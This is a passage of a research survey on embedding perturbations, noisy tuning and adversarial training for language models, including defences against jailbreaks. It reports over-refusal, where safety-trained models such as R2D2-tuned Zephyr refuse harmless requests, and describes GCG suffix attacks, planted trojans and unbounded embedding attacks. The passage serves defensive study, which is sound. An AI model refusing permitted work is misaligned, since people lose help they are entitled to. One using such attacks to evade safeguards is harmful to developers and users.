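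There is also some evidence that a longer search gives real protection. When Raina and colleagues increased the number of search steps in DDi-AT from three to seven, its accuracy under PWWS measured before the test fell from 61.1% to 40.1%, but its accuracy measured after the test rose from 23.1% to 31.2%. This agrees with the benchmark's finding that longer perturbations help, and gradient masking through overconfidence can't explain the improvement here.

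#### Robustness without perturbations

Raina and colleagues then used the temperature during training instead, dividing the scores by 200. A gap of 2 between two scores becomes 0.01, which gives a probability of only about 0.50. The original gap must be 400 to give a probability of 0.88. They hoped this would move texts further from the boundary between the classes.

The training perturbed neither the texts nor the embeddings. After the temperature test, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS, while clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. Adding FreeLB brought no further improvement, with accuracies of 25.2% and 30.0%. On this dataset, changing one number in the loss gave more protection than FreeLB alone, with almost no extra computation.

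### Larger classifiers

These comparisons used models with at most a few hundred million weights. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial augmentation on classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They made the classifiers from Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models by replacing the output layer with one that chooses between two classes. The tasks included detecting spam and classifying IMDB reviews.

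In this threat model, the attacker adds a short, possibly nonsensical string of tokens to the end of the text instead of substituting words within it. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with ten arbitrary tokens. It uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. It requires access to the model's weights, and Howe and colleagues ran it separately on each text.

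Larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to attack. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds of 1,000 examples that included attacked texts. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each example takes more computation in a larger model. Larger models were also often more robust to a threat model that they hadn't been trained on.

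The attacker kept the advantage at every model size. Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, and on logarithmic axes the curves had slopes below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much compute forces the attacker to use only twice as much. The curves shifted in the defender's favour as the models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage with very large models if the trend continues. The main defence was training on attacked texts, so the study doesn't show whether embedding perturbations would scale better or worse.

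Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FreeLB as a baseline for a larger base model, LLaMA-3 with 8 billion weights, in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. They attacked the model with misspellings and word substitutions on four tasks: judging whether a claim is true (FEVER), answering questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), and answering questions that test common sense (CSQA) and social understanding (SIQA).

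| Task | Base model, clean | FreeLB, clean | Base model, attacked | FreeLB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |
| SIQA | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |

Clean accuracy rose on all four tasks, but accuracy under attack rose on only two and fell by more than half on CSQA. Abouzaid and colleagues think that protection against small movements of the embeddings doesn't reliably extend to changes of whole words, a mismatch that also affected earlier defences based on norm bounds.

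Some of these figures are hard to believe. The base model did better on HotpotQA under attack than on clean questions. FreeLB's 30-point gain on clean SIQA questions is also far larger than any gain it achieved on BERT-type models, which suggests that the base model and the FreeLB model differ in more than the perturbations. The results include no comparison with adversarial augmentation.

Abouzaid and colleagues propose a defence that combines three methods. The first refuses inputs that make the model's first output token unusually uncertain, the second trains the model to indicate when its answer is uncertain, and the third removes the dominant direction from the hidden states. A small network chooses which method to use for each input. The combined defence's accuracy under attack was 80% to 94%, well above FreeLB's, but these figures exclude the questions it refused to answer. On SIQA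 it refused 97% of the attacked questions, so its 94% accuracy covers only the remaining 3%. FreeLB cannot refuse questions, so its accuracy covers all of them. The third method on its own also answered every question, and it beat FreeLB under attack on all four tasks, with accuracies of 71% to 76%.

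## 2023 to 2026: random embedding noise in instruction tuning

A freshly pre-trained language model predicts how a text continues, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer by training it further on thousands of instructions paired with good responses.

Instruction datasets are tiny compared with the models, which raises the same worry about overfitting as fine-tuning BERT on RTE. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTUNE*, tried a very simple remedy, adding random noise to the embeddings without searching for harmful directions or using an extra penalty. On one benchmark, the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer rose from 30% to 65%. Perturbing embeddings had never improved a classifier by nearly that much. However, judging a chat model is harder than counting correct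 labels, and a good part of the gain may come from how the judge worked.

### How NEFTune adds noise

For a training example with L tokens and d numbers per embedding, NEFTune replaces the embeddings X with

X′ = X + (α/√(L·d)) · ε, with each entry of ε uniform between −1 and 1

and then trains with the ordinary loss. It draws new noise at every step and adds none once training ends. The method needs no extra passes through the network, so it costs almost nothing.

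With α = 5, a sequence of L = 512 tokens and embeddings of d = 4,096 numbers, √(Ld) is about 1,448, so no entry moves by more than 5/1,448, or about 0.0035. The square of a uniform draw between −1 and 1 averages 1/3, so the noise on the whole sequence has a Euclidean length of about 5/√3, or 2.9. L and d cancel out, so this total is the same for a text of any length. A longer text spreads it over more tokens, so a token typically moves by about 0.13 in a sequence of 512 tokens and by 0.41 in a sequence of 50.

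Jain and colleagues took NEFTune's scaling rule from FreeLB. In effect, NEFTune keeps FreeLB's random starting point, drops the gradient steps, and uses a larger radius. Its noise is additive, unlike Zhang and Yang's, so it moves small and large entries equally.

Jain and colleagues checked whether the noise turns tokens into other tokens by adding it to 5,200 training examples and finding the nearest token embedding at every position. Up to α = 15, the largest value in their main experiments, the nearest embedding was always the original token's. At α = 25 and above, some noised embeddings were closest to a different token's.

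### Results on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval consists of 805 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 picks the tested model's answer. Jain and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on four datasets. The lengths in the table are averages in characters.

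| Dataset | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, noise | Answer length, no noise | Answer length, noise | Length in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 375 | 1,062 | 270 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 864 | 1,404 | 1,356 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,011 | 1,497 | 1,277 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 1,101 | 1,694 | 649 |

Alpaca is the outlier, and it is an odd dataset for this benchmark because its responses came from Text-Davinci-003, the model that AlpacaEval uses as the opponent. A model that imitated those responses perfectly would win about half the time, so it can only reach 65% by departing from its training data. On the other three datasets, the noise added 7.5 to 9.3 points.

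Noise also helped larger models. On Evol-Instruct, it raised the win rate from 72.61% to 82.04% for a model with 13 billion weights and from 75.03% to 88.81% for one with 70 billion. The gains were smaller with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model and training only small added matrices. On Alpaca with QLoRA, noise added at most 5 points for the 7-billion model, 10 for the 13-billion model and 2 for an older model with 30 billion weights.

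With 805 prompts, a win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the main results. Jain and colleagues chose between α = 5, 10 and 15 by their AlpacaEval scores, which would normally inflate a method's results, but the three settings scored within about two points of each other.

The choice of judge matters much more. With ChatGPT as the judge instead of GPT-4, the gain in win rate on Alpaca was 14 points (from 48.3% to 62.6%) instead of 35. The gain on Evol-Instruct fell from 9 points to 5, and the gain on ShareGPT was less than 1 point.

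Jain and colleagues also tested the models on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and the ability to avoid common misconceptions (MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA). Scores were about the same with and without noise, so the noise affected the models' writing far more than their knowledge.

SymNoise, a variant of NEFTune from later in 2023, uses noise entries of exactly −1 or +1 instead of uniform draws. Its reported win rate for LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca is 69.04%, about four points above NEFTune's, but Alpaca is also the dataset where longer answers are most likely to have helped.

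### Longer answers or better ones

The noised models' answers were longer on every dataset, and nearly three times as long on Alpaca. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that both people and models tend to rate longer answers higher, but argue that length can't account for the whole gain.

To test this, they took a LLaMA-1 model tuned on Alpaca without noise and made it write longer answers, either by asking for them in the prompt or by blocking the end-of-answer token until the answer had 250 tokens.

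| Model tuned on Alpaca | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 32.36% | 375 |
| No noise, end blocked until 250 tokens | 38.58% | 1,111 |
| No noise, asked for a comprehensive answer | 42.14% | 495 |
| No noise, asked for a long answer | 44.84% | 614 |
| No noise, asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.01% | 621 |
| Noise | 61.99% | 1,058 |

Blocking the end token made responses as long as the noised model's but raised the score by only 6 points, so GPT-4 doesn't simply reward any long text. This control is rather weak, because a model that can't stop after finishing its answer will probably ramble, and a sensible judge would mark it down.

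The prompts are a better control, and they recovered about half of the gain (15.7 of 29.6 points) with answers only 59% as long as the noised model's. None of the controls produced naturally written answers of about 1,060 characters, so the other half of the gain could come from higher quality or from the remaining 440 characters.

Some evidence suggests that answer length does not explain the gap in win rate between noised models and the standard model. On Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge, noise with α = 15 produced answers of 820 characters and a win rate of 61.9%, while α = 5 produced answers of 1,062 characters and a win rate of 62.6%. Gaussian noise lengthened answers to 1,371 characters, but the win rate fell slightly, to 60.9%. Among noised models, win rate therefore barely varied with length. Length could still explain the gap with the standard model if the judge's preference for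 longer answers levels off below 800 characters.

Jain and colleagues also checked whether the longer answers were just more repetitive, and found repetition rates nearly identical. But for models tuned on Alpaca, they measured only the first 50 tokens of each answer, so they would have missed any padding towards the end.

The researchers then judged 140 pairs of answers themselves, in random order. They preferred the noised model's answer in 88 cases and the standard model's in 30, with 22 draws, which is a win rate of 74.6% without the draws. GPT-4 made the same kind of comparison and preferred the noised model 92.8% of the time. The smaller margin among the human judges suggests that GPT-4 exaggerates the improvement. The noised model's answers were also longer, which may have influenced the human judges too.

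Jain and colleagues did not compare answers of equal length or adjust the win rate statistically for length, either of which would be a more direct test than any of these.

### Does the noise prevent overfitting?

Jain and colleagues suspect that noise keeps a model from copying incidental features of the tuning data, such as its formatting, exact wording and typical length, and so lets it draw more on what it learned in pre-training. Their measurements partly support this. Compared with a model tuned on Alpaca without noise, one tuned with noise had a clearly higher loss on Alpaca itself, measured without noise, and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, which neither had trained on. The noise-tuned model's answers to training prompts also shared fewer word sequences with the dataset's answers.

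Other results in the same paper fit less well with the idea that noise works by preventing memorisation. The gain from noise on Alpaca (with ChatGPT as the judge) was 14.6 points after one epoch, 14.3 after three and 10.7 after nine. If noise prevented memorisation, the gain should grow with more training, because the model sees every example again in each epoch.

The answer lengths also don't fit this explanation well. Noise moved the answers further from the length of the training responses on Alpaca, but closer on Evol-Instruct, where answers grew from 864 to 1,404 characters and the training responses averaged 1,356. This comparison is rough because AlpacaEval's prompts differ from those in the datasets. Still, the noise seems to lengthen answers regardless of the training data. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation for why the method works.

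The gain doesn't depend on changing the embeddings. When Jain and colleagues froze them during tuning, the win rate was 61.1%, compared with 62.6% when they tuned all the weights. The cause of the gain, whatever it is, differs from the effect Miyato and colleagues saw in 2016, when adversarial training pushed the embeddings of "good" and "bad" apart.

The paper also compares NEFTune directly with FreeLB, which uses adversarial perturbations. On Evol-Instruct, LLaMA-1-7B had a win rate of 62.3% with ordinary tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. The comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and the paper does not report answer lengths for it, so the judge might have preferred NEFTune's answers only because they were longer.

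### A clinical test that length can't inflate

In *Beyond Fine-tuning*, Christophe, Raha and colleagues (2024) independently tested NEFTune on medical questions. They tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, on about 500 million tokens of mostly medical instructions. They also tuned versions of both models that had first been pre-trained further on clinical text.

They scored each multiple-choice question by computing the probability the model assigned to each proposed answer and taking the most probable one as its choice. The model doesn't generate any text, so longer responses can't raise its score. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when NEFTune replaced ordinary tuning.

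| Model | MedQA | USMLE | MMLU (medical) | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.44 | −0.66 | +2.05 | +0.46 |
| Mistral 7B, clinical pre-training | +4.33 | +0.14 | +1.17 | −1.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +4.33 | −2.63 | +0.47 | +1.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, clinical pre-training | +1.25 | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.05 |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons. This surprised Christophe and colleagues, who knew NEFTune as a way to improve writing. Nearly all of the gain was on MedQA, and the other three benchmarks changed by an average of less than 0.1 points. The MedQA training questions in the tuning data don't seem to explain this, because the data included far more questions from MedMCQA, where the noise made little difference.

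The strength of the noise is also somewhat uncertain. The paper gives the scaling factor as √(α/(L·d)), with α inside the square root. If the code uses this formula, the noise vectors at α = 5 were only 45% as long as in the original method.

Together with the multiple-choice results of Jain and colleagues, this makes a large general improvement unlikely. NEFTune seems to make little difference on questions with fixed answers, apart from an unexplained gain on one medical exam. Its large effects appear only when a judge rates free-text answers.

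### What happens when the prompt changes

Jain and colleagues tested their models only on ordinary prompts, as did Christophe and colleagues, so neither paper measured whether the noise makes a model more robust to typos, rewordings or attacks. Jain and colleagues also say they did not rigorously evaluate whether the noise affects toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests.

There are reasons to expect little protection from this noise. It never moved a token's embedding as far as its nearest neighbour, so the model never trained on anything resembling a changed word. Typos move the input further still, because changing one letter often breaks a word into several unrelated tokens. The model then receives different embeddings, and often more of them. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested five families of tokeniser, the program that splits text into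 tokens. They found that changing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words at the same rate of corruption.

To make chat models tolerate messy prompts, people have mostly added noise to the text rather than the embeddings. This lets them imitate the errors that users make.

### Altered instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned four open models on about 123,000 examples, altering the instructions in none, some or all of them. They divided the altered instructions equally among six kinds of edit:

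- deleting common function words, such as "the" and "of"
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words
- replacing a quarter of the words with BERT's suggestions
- inserting extra words, also suggested by BERT
- misspelling a quarter of the words

They left the rest of each example unchanged, including any passage the instruction referred to. For testing, they altered benchmark instructions in the same six ways. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

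| Model | Benchmark | Normal prompts, normal tuning | Normal prompts, noisy tuning | Altered prompts, normal tuning | Altered prompts, noisy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | MMLU | 78.1 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama 70B | BBH | 81.8 | 81.7 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 72B | BBH | 83.8 | 83.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 72B | GSM8K | 90.0 | 90.2 | 55.0 | 55.9 |

In the table, "noisy tuning" means that every training instruction was altered, and "altered prompts" means that every test instruction was. The largest gain was Llama's on MMLU, where altering the prompts lowered the normally tuned model's score by 6.7 points and noisy tuning recovered 1.4 of them. The other gains were under a point or zero. The test mixes all six edits, so it doesn't show whether the training helped more with misspellings, for example, than with missing words.

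Some of the loss probably cannot be recovered. In one test question, BERT replaced "correct" with "following" in "Which sentence has the correct adjective order". The question then had no right answer, and the model's choice was counted as wrong.

The GSM8K scores also seem usable only where none or all of the prompts were altered. Before any tuning, Qwen 72B scored 88.8% with normal prompts, 14.9% with a quarter of them altered and 53.0% with all of them altered. It's hard to see how altering more prompts could raise the score. This is roughly the pattern one would get by counting only the correct answers to altered problems and dividing by the total number of problems.

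More surprisingly, the wording of the training instructions mattered little. Alajrami and colleagues also tuned Llama 8B on a version of Alpaca with all the words in each instruction shuffled. Tested on normal prompts, it scored 62.3 on BBH and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 after tuning on readable instructions. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The model may have inferred each task from the rest of the training example. The benchmark prompts also make the task easier to identify, because they include several solved examples.

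### Misspelled text

Tao and colleagues got larger gains with character noise. They continued training the upper layers of several language models on noisy text, then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each model's next-token probabilities for clean and corrupted versions of the same sentence. This symmetric variant of KL divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69.

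Training on noise lowered the average divergence from 0.30 to 0.17 when one character in ten was replaced at random. When one word in ten was deleted, the divergence started at 0.17 and barely changed, perhaps because deleting words had done less damage to begin with.

The improvement carried over to some classification tasks. Tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on noisy examples raised its accuracy on SST-2 film reviews by 5% at a noise rate of 0.1 and by 19% at a rate of 0.3. Accuracy on clean reviews did not change. Tao and colleagues caution that the gain is smaller when a task depends only on the most probable label, since many shifts in the probabilities don't change which label that is.

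For models that turn sentences into vectors for search, training with noise protected only against the kind of noise used. In one experiment, half of the training pairs matched a sentence with a misspelled copy of itself. With one character in ten corrupted, the model then kept 59% of its clean performance on a sentence-similarity test instead of 52%, but it became no more robust to missing words.

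CANINE did better without any noise in training. It reads text character by character, so a typo changes only one unit of its input. After the same training on clean pairs, it kept 70%, compared with 49% to 55% for three models that read word pieces.

### Random tokenisation

A trainer can also change how the text is split into tokens without changing the text. A tokeniser whose vocabulary includes "revolution" normally encodes it as a single token, but could also split it into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or into single letters. The model looks up a different set of embeddings for each split.

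In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, using ten random tokenisations of each of 10,000 examples. They compared an existing method, which repeatedly splits a random token in two, with their own methods, which make all tokenisations with the same number of splits equally likely.

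| Tuning | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| Repeated splitting, light | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Repeated splitting, moderate | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Equal chances, light | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Equal chances, moderate | 96.2% | 95.6% |

A moderate amount of randomness removed nearly all of the loss without reducing normal accuracy. Steger and colleagues then searched for the most harmful tokenisation of each question. This attack reduced the normally tuned model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, but the model tuned with their equal-chances method still scored 69.6%.

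Random pixel noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues' networks almost no protection against an attacker. Random tokenisation probably works better because the trainer and the attacker draw from the same finite set of tokenisations, so training covers the kind of input the attacker can choose.

However, the attacker has to submit tokens directly, which is easy with an open model but not in a chat window, where the service's tokeniser splits whatever the user types. Questions about letters are also unusually sensitive to how text is split. On six ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, random tokenisation lowered the scores of an untuned Llama model with 8 billion weights by 2 to 7 points. The fine-tuning experiments change only the tokenisation, not the text, so they don't show whether this training helps with typos or rewordings.

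### What noisy tuning data changes inside a model

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) examines how noise in the training data affects a model's hidden states. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, a small Qwen2 model and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Between 20% and 40% of the training examples contained typos, grammatical errors or wrong answers, and all test examples were clean.

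Wrong answers did the most harm. Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% when 40% of the sentiment labels were flipped, but only to 94.2% when 40% of the examples had typos. Typos were mostly harmless, but the paper overstates their benefit when it says they mostly improved performance. Its table shows an improvement in only 12 of 27 cases. One of these is a gain of more than 8 points for GPT-2 on question answering at the highest noise level. GPT-2 had lost slightly at the two lower levels, so the gain looks like an error or the result of an unlucky baseline.

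The researchers compared each model tuned on noisy data with the same model tuned on clean data, layer by layer. Attention barely differed, with tokens drawing information from the same other tokens in nearly the same order of importance. The early layers also arranged the test examples in almost the same way. The differences were mainly in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task, and were greatest after training on wrong answers. Hidden states had shifted even for test examples on which both models gave the same answer, so noise can change a model internally without changing its accuracy.

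This agrees with the small effects that Alajrami and colleagues found. A model can still learn roughly the same task from a damaged instruction if the response is right. NEFTune also leaves the target response intact, but their study didn't include noise on embeddings, so it can't explain why such noise would make answers longer.

### Random embeddings at inference

Random embeddings can also be used without training. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) adds a short sequence of random vectors before or after the prompt's embeddings, matching the average and spread of the model's own embeddings. The vectors receive attention mainly at the start of the answer, which makes the first few tokens more varied, so repeated attempts at a mathematics problem produce more varied solutions. The gains were largest for base models prompted in a chat format they had never been tuned for. One Qwen model with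 1.5 billion weights improved from 34.4% to 61.6% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Models already tuned for chat gained little, and Llama 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.8% to 76.3% when the random vectors came before the prompt.

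## 2024 to 2026: adversarial perturbations as a defence against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. In 2024, researchers began defending against jailbreaks by training chat models against adversarial perturbations, using the min-max objective that earlier work had applied to classifiers. The random noise used in instruction tuning was not meant to prevent jailbreaks.

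A chat model can answer a request in many ways, whereas a classifier has one correct label for each text, so the trainer supplies a harmful request x, a safe answer y such as a refusal, and often a harmful answer ŷ that an attacker would want. In this section, attack success is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack, usually as judged by another language model. A low share is not enough to show that a defence is good, because a model that refused every request would score 0%.

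### The cost of searching for prompts

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training, because an attack on an earlier version of the model may no longer work. As with word substitutions, finding attacks is slow because text is discrete. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but still has to run the model on each one to see whether it helps.

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on prompts found with GCG, the token search that Howe and colleagues also used. It takes only five search steps per update, but tries 512 candidates in each. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each harmful example in R2D2. Their own methods perturb embeddings with ten gradient steps and need only 10 passes in each direction, because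 one gradient shows how to change every number in every embedding at once.

On one graphics processor, a weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding perturbations. At those speeds, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days, and the 780 updates of CAT, one of the new methods, would take 42 minutes. Xhonneux and colleagues report an overall 299-fold reduction in computation, but their own count of passes gives that figure for their other method, CAPO, and a reduction of about 708-fold for CAT. Some of the reduction comes from smaller batches and fewer updates. For a single adversarial example, it is about 128-fold.

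### Latent adversarial training

Training can also perturb hidden states. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2018) and Singh and colleagues (2019) did this with image classifiers to protect against small pixel changes while losing less accuracy on unaltered images. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to larger text models to protect against failures that developers had not foreseen.

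The min-max objective is the same as for embeddings, but δ is now added partway through the network. The loss is L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where f is the layers below that point and g is the layers above it. Casper and colleagues also keep the perturbed values between the smallest and largest values in the unperturbed batch, to keep the search away from hidden states the network never produces.

The researchers want to protect against failures that developers haven't thought of, rather than against an attacker who can reach the hidden states. They suspect that these failures are easier to trigger from inside the network, where it represents concepts more compactly than in text. Searching the hidden states can reveal failures without first finding a prompt that causes them. But some hidden states correspond to no possible input, so part of the search may be wasted on failures that no prompt could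 cause.

#### Experiments with trojans and unseen attacks

Casper and colleagues first planted trojans in their models. A trojan is a hidden behaviour, learned from altered training data, that appears only with a particular trigger. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data with adversarial perturbations to the input or embeddings, adversarial perturbations to the hidden states, or random perturbations of the same norm to the hidden states. They measured clean performance, resistance to new kinds of attack, and how well fine-tuning had removed the trojans.

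They tried several layers and chose those that gave both good clean performance and good robustness. In text models, fairly early layers worked best. The main experiments perturb layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa-v3-large and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat.

The method worked best on images. For each type of training, the researchers varied the norm bound and plotted a curve of the best available combinations of clean and robust accuracy. Latent training improved the area under this curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, for unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%.

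For text classification, DeBERTa had to recognise passages that describe someone being injured. Each trojan was a mislabelled passage repeated 250 times in the training data, and the unseen attacks were passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. Latent training improved the area by 1.1% more than perturbing embeddings did for the written attacks, and by 1.0% more for the trojans. Gaps this small could partly reflect extra tuning, since latent training requires choosing a layer and embedding-space training doesn't. Latent training beat random noise mainly where a model balanced clean and robust performance.

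Latent training gave mixed results in text generation. On one dataset, it removed trojans from Llama-2 better than embedding-space training did, but on another, with the same trojans, it did worse. In some runs, all three types of training, including training with random noise, strengthened the trojans, although the training data contained no triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that latent training is less predictable and needs more careful configuration. They did not test latent training against jailbreaks.

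### Pushing hidden states towards a harmful answer

This original version is untargeted, so it searches for any perturbation that makes the desired answer less likely. In a chat model, such a perturbation could turn a refusal into harmless nonsense. Casper and colleagues suggested targeting specific harmful outputs instead, and Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version later in 2024.

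Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, summarise the search as finding the δ that maximises

log p(ŷ | x, h + λ·δ/‖δ‖)

where h is the hidden state at the chosen layer and λ is the length of the perturbation. The trainer leaves the perturbation in place and updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway. This requires a harmful answer for every request in the training data, so the method gives up some of the original ambition of protecting against failures nobody has foreseen.

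### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues also aim at specific harmful answers, but perturb the embeddings. Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

averaged over the training data. Here δ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer ŷ most likely, and y is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third trains the model to give good answers y′ to ordinary requests x′. Without the third term, a model can learn to refuse everything.

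The second term has no lower limit, since the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to take over the training and make models refuse harmless requests. They therefore almost switch it off once it reaches a cut-off, usually −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. (The formula in the main text has this the wrong way round, but the appendix explains it correctly.)

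Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model under attack with a copy of the original model, p₀, that receives the unperturbed request:

h = log [p(y | x + δ)/p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ)/p₀(ŷ | x)]

Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))², so with β = 0.25 the target is h = 2. At this target, the model under attack favours the refusal over the harmful answer about 7.4 (e²) times as strongly as the original model does without an attack. Going beyond the target also increases the loss, which discourages the model from moving too far from the original.

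Both methods limit the length of each token's perturbation to a fraction of the average embedding length. This fraction was 0.05 for Mistral and Llama-2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3 trained with CAT, the paper gives 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another.

#### Attack success and usefulness

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The table gives the success rates of three automated attacks, each tried on 40 harmful requests, and three measures of usefulness. MMLU is the knowledge test from the previous section. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores chat answers out of 10. The last column is the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

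| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100% |
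| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5% |
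| Llama-2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95% |

(The paper's table labels the Zephyr model CAPO where the text describes CAT, and the text gives 40% for PAIR against R2D2.)

The attacks worked far less often after training, though CAT gave Phi-3 no protection against PAIR and gave Mistral very little. With 40 requests, an observed success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The models' scores fell more in conversation than on the knowledge test. Zephyr's MMLU score fell by 3.6 points, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51, nearly a quarter.

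The perturbations seem to provide the protection. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 on the same kind of preference data without the perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, down for one model and up for the other. They didn't test random perturbations, but a version of CAPO with one gradient step lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, so the search for a perturbation may not need many steps.

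They also checked for gradient masking by attacking the embeddings without a norm bound. This attack succeeded against every model, so the gradients could still guide an attack. Its success also means the training offers little protection against someone who has the weights and can feed the model arbitrary vectors.

### Refusing harmless requests

The last column of the table shows over-refusal, in which a model rejects requests it should answer. R2D2 made Zephyr refuse more than half of the harmless requests. It would refuse "Tell me a story" but answer "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands in general. Xhonneux and colleagues found that wording also affected its response to harmful requests.

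Ordinary benchmarks can miss this. A chat model normally receives each prompt inside a template that marks the user's turn. Researchers used this template when testing safety but often left it out when testing knowledge. Safety training may affect the model mainly when the template is present, so a model can look safe in one test and useful in the other without being both at once. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

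Stronger adversarial training makes models less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying the perturbation size and β. Some versions resisted GCG well but lost all their usefulness, while others were less robust but slightly more useful than the original.

### From perturbed vectors to real prompts

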